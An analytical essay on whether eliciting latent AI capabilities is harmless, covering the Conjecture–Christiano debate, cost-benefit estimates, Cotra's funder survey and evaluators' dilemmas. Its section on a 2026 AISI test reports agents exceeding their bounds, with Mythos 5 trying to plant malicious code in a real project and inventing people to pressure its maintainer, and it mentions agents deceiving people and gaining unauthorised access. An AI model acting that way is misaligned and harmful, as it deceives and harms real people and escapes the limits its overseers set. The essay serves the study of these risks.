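Conjecture argued in a post that no clear line separates closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that this was no objection to Paul Christiano, the post's main target, because Christiano had counted closing overhangs as a benefit of discovering capabilities. Both sides accepted that elicitation means having abilities sooner, but they disagreed about whether that is bad.

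The fact that a model already had an ability is little evidence that eliciting it is harmless. A cyberattack harms its victim just as much if the attacker's model had the skill before anyone found it. A misaligned system may not be able to use an ability latent in its weights, and rivals don't react to an ability until they have evidence of it. In all three threat models, the harm depends on who can use the ability or who knows about it, and elicitation can change both.

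### Who could have reached the ability without help

For misuse, whether eliciting an existing ability is harmless depends on how soon each attacker could have elicited it without help. Suppose a new scaffold makes an open-weight model much better at breaking into company networks. Ten skilled groups would have built the scaffold themselves within a month, while another 1,000 attackers would have had to wait 18 months for someone to publish something similar. Publishing it today gives the skilled groups 10 extra attacker-months of use in total and gives the others 18,000. A skilled group would have to be 1,800 times as dangerous as one of the other attackers for the two totals to add the same risk.

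In a takeover, the system itself could do the harm. Strong models have rewritten a bare scaffold until it worked about as well as professional products, so publishing a good scaffold gives such a system little that it couldn't make itself. A model that only answers customers can't fine-tune itself, however, so a company that trains an ability into it does something the model couldn't do alone.

The effect on competition depends mainly on when rivals would have found the ability. Conjecture pointed out that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so a discovery that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to the rest. It also warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own. Fifty discoveries that each bring progress forward by a week would together bring it forward by almost a year if their effects don't overlap, even though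 each discoverer could fairly call their own part small.

Conjecture illustrated the danger with a graph in which a "small" early increase in progress brings catastrophe much closer. Shah objected that the increase equaled all the progress the field would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. Hardly any single discovery is that big. Conjecture answered that it had meant the graph only to illustrate compounding, but the objection stands because the size of the effect was the point in dispute.

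### Christiano's case for finding out

Christiano thought that faster progress had probably gone from beneficial to harmful overall around the time of GPT-3. He defends particular kinds of work on the grounds that they bring large benefits and do little to speed up progress.

He applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought it makes models more useful but doesn't appear to increase the kinds of capability directly relevant to risk, so it speeds up dangerous AI only indirectly. He compared withholding such methods to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

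The distinction between useful and risky capabilities is reasonable for training that makes a chatbot polite or keeps it on topic, but it is harder to maintain when training agents. General weaknesses, such as poor time management, held back the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for hacking. A company that wants to sell a good programming agent will try to fix those weaknesses, so ordinary commercial training could help an attacker more than OpenAI's training on hacking puzzles did.

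Christiano made a separate case for sharing information about what models can do. He was writing in 2023 about ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR and that he had helped to start. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times the cost of the acceleration it causes, for several reasons:

- Developers who underestimate a model protect it badly, both against theft and against the model itself.
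- Governments respond largely to the capabilities they can see.
- Published results mostly inform outsiders, because people who work with models every day already have a good idea of what they can do.
- The companies pushing hardest were already short of computing power and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would add little.

He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. The estimate covers test results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small details of an agent's design that are hard to separate from the results. It doesn't cover building better agents to make AI safer, a strategy he strongly discouraged.

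The figure of 5 to 10 is not based on data, and events since then give it mixed support. The US government's reaction to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 shows that a visible ability can prompt a government to act within days. But the demonstration apparently gave attackers almost nothing new, so the government may have acted quickly without understanding much more than before.

Christiano's strongest argument about takeover is that a good scaffold may let a weak model do the work of a stronger one. Society would then have the same abilities from a model that is less likely to deceive its developers, and people could read the steps in between. In 2023 he thought such agents could become as useful as humans before they showed any serious tendency to game their objectives. That view hasn't held up well, given how often METR found agents deceiving people or exceeding their authority on hard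 tasks. Developers have also moved much of the reasoning from the scaffold into the weights. But he may still be right that, of two equally capable systems, the one whose intermediate steps people can read and check is easier to supervise.

### Putting numbers on the side effects

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, one reply, probably by Christiano, asked the critics to be quantitative and offered a simple model of how much harm safety research does by speeding up AI:

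$$\frac{\text{harm from acceleration}}{\text{benefit to safety}} = A \times B \times C.$$

$A$ is the share of all AI researchers who work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for all of humanity), with an estimate of 1% to 10%. $B$ is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing safety projects, as a share of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. $C$ is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The guesses in the reply were 10% for $B$ and 10 for $C$, which puts the ratio between 1% and 10%.

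If $A$ is 5%, safety researchers bring capabilities forward by 5% × 10% = 0.5% of a year, or just under two days, in each year of work. Each of those days does as much harm as ten days of safety research do good, so the total harm is worth about 18 days of safety research. The benefit is a full year of safety research, so the ratio of harm to benefit is 5%.

The reply lowered its own estimate to about 1%, because capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest comes from better hardware, experience with products and the training of new researchers. The reply added that if researchers ruled out 30% of possible safety topics to avoid side effects, they would lose much more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

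Most of the disagreement is about $B$. According to the reply, many safety researchers would put it nearer 100%, and some would put it at ten times that for good alignment work, meaning such work speeds up capabilities more than direct work on capabilities does. With the other factors unchanged, the ratio would be 10% to 100% in the first case and 100% to 1,000% in the second.

$B$ must be far above 10% for many kinds of elicitation. Someone who builds and publishes a better scaffold is doing nearly the same work as a capabilities researcher, whatever their reasons. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a similar point about attempts to improve models specifically for safety research. Poor conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks without a known answer plausibly hold back both safety research and general AI research, so fixing these problems would speed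 up both.

$C$ may also have risen. The reply predicted that it would grow as the wider world started adapting to AI, because acceleration would then cut short more useful preparation. The formula also counts only the harm from acceleration, not the harm from an attacker who downloads the published scaffold, so it can't show that publishing one is safe even if all three guesses are right.

### Conjecture's burden of proof

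Conjecture compared advancing capabilities to stealing, which most people accept may sometimes be necessary, but only on very good evidence. It wanted an overwhelming case for any such advance, for two reasons. People who advance capabilities gain money and prestige, so plausible arguments for doing it will turn up whether or not they are sound. And any group can go ahead without asking the others, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone.

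Shah doubted that these incentives influenced safety researchers much. At DeepMind and CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, he had found other motives more typical, including discomfort at possibly contributing to a catastrophe and social pressure to work on safety. Both sides were generalising from their own workplaces.

Conjecture had a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model. A method that does no harm with GPT-3 may do harm with GPT-4, and once developers know the method, they will build it into later models from the start. A test of today's model therefore can't establish that publishing the method is safe.

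In the comments, Conjecture said it was mainly concerned about people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify this as helpful for alignment, and less worried about the side effects of ordinary safety research. The estimate of $A \times B \times C$ therefore covers the issue that mattered less to Conjecture. The two sides were closer on deliberate acceleration, which the commenter who made the estimate also considered a much bigger issue than side effects.

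### The evaluators' dilemma

In a discussion below his 2025 post on the AI overhang, Gabriel Alfour applied the criticism to organisations that test models. He argued that METR and AI Village, a project that lets the public watch AI agents at work, face a bad outcome either way. If they fail to bring out a model's relevant abilities, they "build unwarranted confidence that things are ok". If they succeed, competing companies can use their public elicitation work. He accepted that research on the overhang has the same problem, because techniques that get more out of weak models would probably work on newer ones too.

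Evidence from 2024 suggests that missing a model's abilities is a greater danger than helping competitors elicit them. METR's work on GPT-4 agents improved results much less than OpenAI's further training did, so a competitor could have learned little from METR beyond what it would have gained by waiting for the next version. The same evidence implies that outside testers with small budgets can miss a lot.

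Testers can avoid part of the dilemma by publishing what a model did but not how they got it to do it. One participant in the discussion gave the example of an old model that would explain how to make a new biological weapon if someone prompted it in a strange way. Policymakers should know that, but the prompt should stay secret. However, outsiders then can't check the result, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

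Public bodies also pay for elicitation. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds to help it assess dangerous capabilities, according to AISI's list of its work. A government that keeps the best entries to itself gets better tests without helping attackers or companies, but if it publishes them, it has to weigh the same downsides as anyone else.

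### What safety researchers told a funder

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was preparing to fund this kind of measurement at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, through two calls for proposals. One was for benchmarks of what AI agents can do, and the other was for other studies of the real-world abilities and effects of language models. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. To check that she wasn't acting against the judgment of her field, she surveyed 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023) reports the answers of the 30 who replied.

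| Overall view of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a small majority. But support was more hesitant than it appears in the table, since 11 of the 30 who replied said they were torn or found the question complicated when Cotra asked for their first instinct.

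Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about ChatGPT, leaned toward supporting the funding, depending on how it was used. He thought fine-tuning runs under about \$1 million were probably good on balance, but that a \$5 million run to train leading models on a wide variety of games would be bad. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought there was a good chance that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed a dangerous ability.

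Cotra chose whom to ask, her message began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme, and the survey wasn't anonymous. A critic objected that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and that an independent party should have run the survey. Some respondents may have found it awkward to say no. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, whose organisation ran ARC Evals, and made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

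The survey is decent evidence that experienced safety researchers favoured measuring capabilities in 2023, but not that they favoured eliciting them in general, because Open Philanthropy's programme excluded projects to build more capable agents or tools. Soares's worry about false security also remained relevant. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the field still urgently needed more demanding tests, partly because models had already mastered some of the existing ones.

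### A test that reached real people

A test by AISI in July 2026 showed that running a private elicitation test can be dangerous even if nobody publishes anything. The discussion so far has treated private tests as the safest kind of elicitation.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To find the models' maximum capability, the testers switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left the agents connected to the internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

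AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that several attempts had failed only narrowly and because of human vigilance. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs in this setting.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers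 found similar results in models from other companies.

The skills that Mythos 5 used were already in its weights, but the public couldn't access them because AISI tested the models in a configuration that wasn't on sale. An unguarded model, a difficult goal and a connection to the outside world had all been missing until the testers supplied them. So in this case, eliciting the skills added danger as well as knowledge.

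Most of that danger came from the internet connection. AISI could have measured much of the same ability in a sealed network with far less risk, though less realistically, since human attackers use the internet too. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. But a test that is meant to be sealed can be left connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests without cyber safeguards. The testers had meant to keep those models offline, but a third party had set up the environment wrongly. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

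The test still produced valuable knowledge. AISI had never before seen this kind of deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It has since built a simulated version of the test that doesn't endanger any real software project. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

### Three acts against three threats

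Whether elicitation is harmless depends on what the person doing it hands over, and to whom. The table compares a private test, a scaffold that anyone can download, and post-training by a company that intends to sell the result. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Act | Misuse | Takeover | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test | Lowers the risk if the developer acts on the result | Gives useful warning, but the model may do damage during the test | Almost no effect until the result becomes public |
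| Published scaffold | Raises the risk, most of all for open-weight models and less skilled attackers | Adds little for a system that can write its own | Brings a discovery forward, usually by a short time |
| Commercial post-training | Raises the risk by whatever gets past the safeguards, and by far more if the weights get out | Raises the risk by giving the system abilities it couldn't have trained into itself | Raises the risk most, through sales, investment and faster research |

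A private test comes closest to being harmless, but only if the testers contain the model, keep their methods from leaking, and report to someone who can act on what they find. If the developer would release the model regardless of the result, the test carries a small risk for little benefit, which was Soares's complaint. A test can also become less private over time. METR worked inside Anthropic under confidentiality, but any rival or investor can now read its published estimate that progress had doubled.

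Whether publishing a scaffold does more harm than good depends on the model it works with. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, and safety researchers gain a tool they can inspect. If attackers already have the weights, nobody can take the scaffold back. A tester can reduce the harm by publishing the score first and the scaffold after developers have had time to respond. With an open-weight model, though, the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their own systems.

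The argument that eliciting existing abilities is harmless applies least to commercial post-training, which often creates abilities instead of revealing them, makes them available to the system and to paying customers at once, and funds the next model. Such training may still be worth doing, since people benefit from more useful models and it can also improve defences, but a company has to defend it on those grounds. Neither Christiano's estimate of 5 to 10 nor Cotra's survey supports that defence, because the estimate concerns sharing information about models and the survey asked about measuring them.

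Publishing a scaffold will probably do less harm as models get better at writing their own, because fewer attackers will have to wait for someone else to publish one. Training will remain out of attackers' reach for longer, because it also requires access to the model's weights, hardware and money.
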